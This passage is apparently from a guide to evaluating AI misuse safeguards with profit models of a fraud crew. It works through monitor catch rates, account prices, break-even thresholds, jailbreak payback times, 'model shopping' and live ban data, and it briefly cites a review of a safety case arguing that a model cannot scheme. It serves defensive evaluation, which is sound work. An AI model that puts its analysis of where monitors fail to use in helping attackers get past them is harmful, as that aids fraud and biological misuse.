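Real safeguards have gaps like this. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology questions that models should refuse to answer for the general public. The four most cautious models, all from Anthropic's Claude family, refused 94 to 96 percent of the questions overall but answered up to 83 percent of those on one theme, which the researchers don't name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme.

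Classifiers with similar overall flag rates can also miss different kinds of harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) ran three safety classifiers on the answers of models that look up documents before responding. The classifiers flagged 14, 17 and 20 percent of the answers, but each was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm. A crew facing one of them would want to know which kinds it tends to miss, which the overall percentage doesn't show.

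The evaluator should therefore calculate the profit for each request type separately and base the verdict on the highest. This also accounts for differences in what the types earn. With $5 accounts, a type that the monitor catches 20 percent of the time still makes the crew a profit of 58 cents per attempt if each success brings in $2.

An average across request types can make the monitor look too weak when a scheme needs every type. If each fraud requires one answer of each of the ten types, and the crew has no other way to get the three that the monitor always catches, the scheme fails. One scoring rule that Clymer and colleagues propose suits this case because it uses the number of fulfilled requests in the category where the red team got the fewest. An evaluator should use it only after checking that the crew can't do those three steps by hand or with another model.

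### Adding somewhere else to go

Now suppose that the crew could earn $0.10 per attempt by using another company's model. It will stay only while

*v*(1 − *p*) − *c* − *ap* > 0.10.

The crew leaves at a catch rate of 38 percent instead of 48 if accounts cost 50 cents each, and at about 6.9 percent if they cost $5.

At a 40 percent catch rate, the crew could still make 8 cents per attempt from the first developer, but it makes 10 cents elsewhere, so its attacks are displaced rather than deterred. A catch rate above 48 percent would make attacks on the first developer unprofitable, but the crew would still move to the other company. It would give up fraud only if no other fraud were profitable either.

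The developer also doesn't control how long the crew stays away. If the other company improves its monitor and the alternative falls to 3 cents per attempt, the crew will return to the developer with the 40 percent catch rate, even though that developer has changed nothing.

An alternative target also makes new methods less attractive. The $2,000 method adds only 10.5 cents per attempt to what the crew could earn elsewhere, so the payback time rises from 9.8 days to 19. A developer that takes two weeks to fix the weakness would then do so before the crew recovers its $2,000, but only while the other company remains an easier target.

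Marshall and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from trying several models, which they call "model shopping." The least cautious of the 52 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered about 95 percent of the dangerous biology questions alone, and combining six models raised the figure only to 97.5 percent. An attacker refused by one developer may therefore need to find only one permissive model. But the researchers did not grade the answers for accuracy, so the permissive model may be a worse source. The evaluator should value the alternative by what its answers would earn the attacker.

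### Which input changes the verdict

Every input is an estimate, so the evaluator should vary each one over its plausible range. The table changes one input at a time, starting from the case with $5 accounts and a 30 percent catch rate, where the crew loses $1.17 per attempt.

| Input | Range | Profit at the low end | Profit at the high end | Value at which profit is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per success | $0.30–$1.00 | −$1.31 | −$0.82 | $2.17 |
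| Cost per attempt | $0.01–$0.10 | −$1.16 | −$1.25 | None |
| Catch rate | 20–40% | −$0.62 | −$1.72 | 8.7% |
| Account price | $0.50–$5.00 | $0.18 | −$1.17 | $1.10 |

Only the account price changes the verdict. This is also true when accounts start at 50 cents, where no other input in the table turns the crew's profit into a loss. The evaluator should therefore spend any remaining time finding out what accounts cost rather than estimating the cost per attempt more precisely. The developer could remove this crew's profit by keeping the price of accounts above $1.10, without raising the catch rate to 48 percent.

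Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that make the attack profitable. If accounts cost $2, the crew loses 27 cents per attempt, and if accounts cost $5 but each success earns $1, it loses 82 cents. But if accounts cost $2 and each success earns $1, it makes 8 cents. The evaluator should at least test a combination of the inputs that favor the attacker, as long as they describe a believable crew.

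A Monte Carlo simulation does this more thoroughly. It draws every input at random thousands of times and counts how often the crew makes a profit. The resulting percentage depends on how the evaluator draws the inputs, so it is less precise than it looks. If only the account price varies, and every price between 50 cents and $5 is equally likely, the crew makes a profit in 13 percent of draws. If the price is instead as likely to fall between 50 cents and $1 as between $1 and $2, and so on for each doubling, the figure is 34 percent. The evaluator rarely has evidence for choosing between these two assumptions, so the $1.10 threshold is more useful to report than either percentage.

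Another useful check is whether the model gives the attacker a believable income. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes this check for a ten-person ransomware gang. It assumes 200 attacks a year, a 6.4 percent success rate and a ransom of $165,000. The gang would then take in about $2.1 million a year, or perhaps $150,000 per person after costs. According to the paper, this income is plausible compared with a salary of about $30,000 for a Russian cybersecurity professional.

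With 50-cent accounts and a 30 percent catch rate, the fraud crew makes $180 a day, or about $66,000 a year. Split among five people, that is about $13,000 each, which is believable if they could otherwise earn $5 an hour. If the evaluator had assumed 100,000 attempts a day, each member would make $1.3 million a year. The evaluator should suspect that something limits the crew to fewer attempts, such as a shortage of people to collect the money.

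### A one-page report

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, asks developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about them, document their evidence, and plan regular reassessments. It includes a template of questions. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends breaking results down by type of risk, giving the false positive rate, and reporting separately on each major way of deploying a model. Separate reporting matters for fraud because the same model might be available through a chat website with free accounts and through a cloud service that checks customers' identities.

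A report on a profit-based test needs the same information, plus prices and a break-even rate. The entries here are for the fraud crew with $5 accounts.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | Five-person fraud crew, works for profit, makes 1,000 attempts a day |
| System tested | Version of the model and monitor, chat website only, account closed at first flag |
| Catch rate | 30% for each request type the crew could use (60 of 200 attempts for the weakest, interval 24–37%) |
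| False positives | 1 in 1,000 harmless requests |
| Sources of prices | Accounts: two advertisements and one test purchase, with dates. Labor: freelance wages. Earnings per success: a guess |
| Ranges | Earnings $0.30–$1.00, attempts $0.01–$0.10, accounts $0.50–$5.00 |
| Break-even catch rate | 8.7% with $5 accounts, 48% with $0.50 accounts |
| Best alternative | $0.10 per attempt with another company's model |
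| New methods | A $2,000 method pays for itself in 9.8 days, or 19 if the alternative remains. Fixes take 7 days on average |
| Verdict | The crew loses $1.17 per attempt and should leave, probably for the other company |
| What would reverse it | Accounts below $1.10, a catch rate below 8.7% for any useful request type, or fixes that take longer than 9.8 days on average |
| Expiry date | Three months after the test, or as soon as any of those happens |

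The expiry date is included because a monitor can change without anyone planning to weaken it. Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four leading models a few weeks after the first run. The share of dangerous questions refused rose by 28 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell by 15 for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20, and stayed about the same for Claude Opus 4.8. A 15-point drop would leave the example monitor catching 15 percent, still above the required 8.7 percent. A monitor that started at 20 percent would drop to 5 percent and no longer meet the requirement.

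*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a model is unable to scheme against its developer. It recommends that reviewers ask how long such an argument stays valid and why. It also says that the argument should state what observed behavior would invalidate it, partly because the developer was working to add some of the abilities that could undermine it. An AI company can undermine a profit-based verdict just as easily. If the marketing department gives every new account $10 of free credit, resellers have a reason to open accounts in bulk, and the price may soon fall below $1.10.

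### Correcting the estimate with live data

Once the monitor is in use, the developer can compare the test's catch rate with how long attackers' accounts last. If the monitor catches each harmful request with probability *p* and the developer closes the account at the first flag, an account lasts an average of 1/*p* harmful requests. At a 30 percent catch rate, that is 3.3 requests. Suppose staff find that accounts linked to the crew sent an average of 25 harmful requests before being banned. The live catch rate is then about 4 percent, and the crew is making 26 cents per attempt with $5 accounts. The true rate is probably even lower, because the average leaves out accounts the developer never caught.

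The developer can get around that problem by buying accounts on its own service and watching what happens to them. Google's researchers bought phone-verified Google accounts for *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), and Google disabled 68 percent of the first 2,217 within a month. That figure is more than a decade old and includes accounts disabled for any reason, so an AI developer should measure its own rate.

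The same researchers recommend using the market price of accounts as an early warning that defenses are failing. In the example, a fall from $5 to $2 would justify checking the monitor and sign-up process, and a fall below $1.10 would reverse the verdict. But if half of the accounts no longer worked, a price of $1 would not reverse it, because each working account would still cost the crew $2.

Developers also need to track the price of jailbreaks. If a seller develops the $2,000 method and offers it to many crews for $200 each, a crew's payback time falls to about one day, and few developers could respond faster than that. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that buys jailbreaks on the black market once they cost less than its modeled attacker might spend, and trains its safeguards against them.

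If live data contradict the test, the developer should replace the input that the data measure directly and recalculate, instead of adjusting several inputs until the model fits. Suppose accounts still cost $5, but the crew is as active as ever two months after the model predicted it would leave. The developer should first check which requests are getting through. If nearly all are of one or two types, the test's catch rate was an average over requests that the crew doesn't make.
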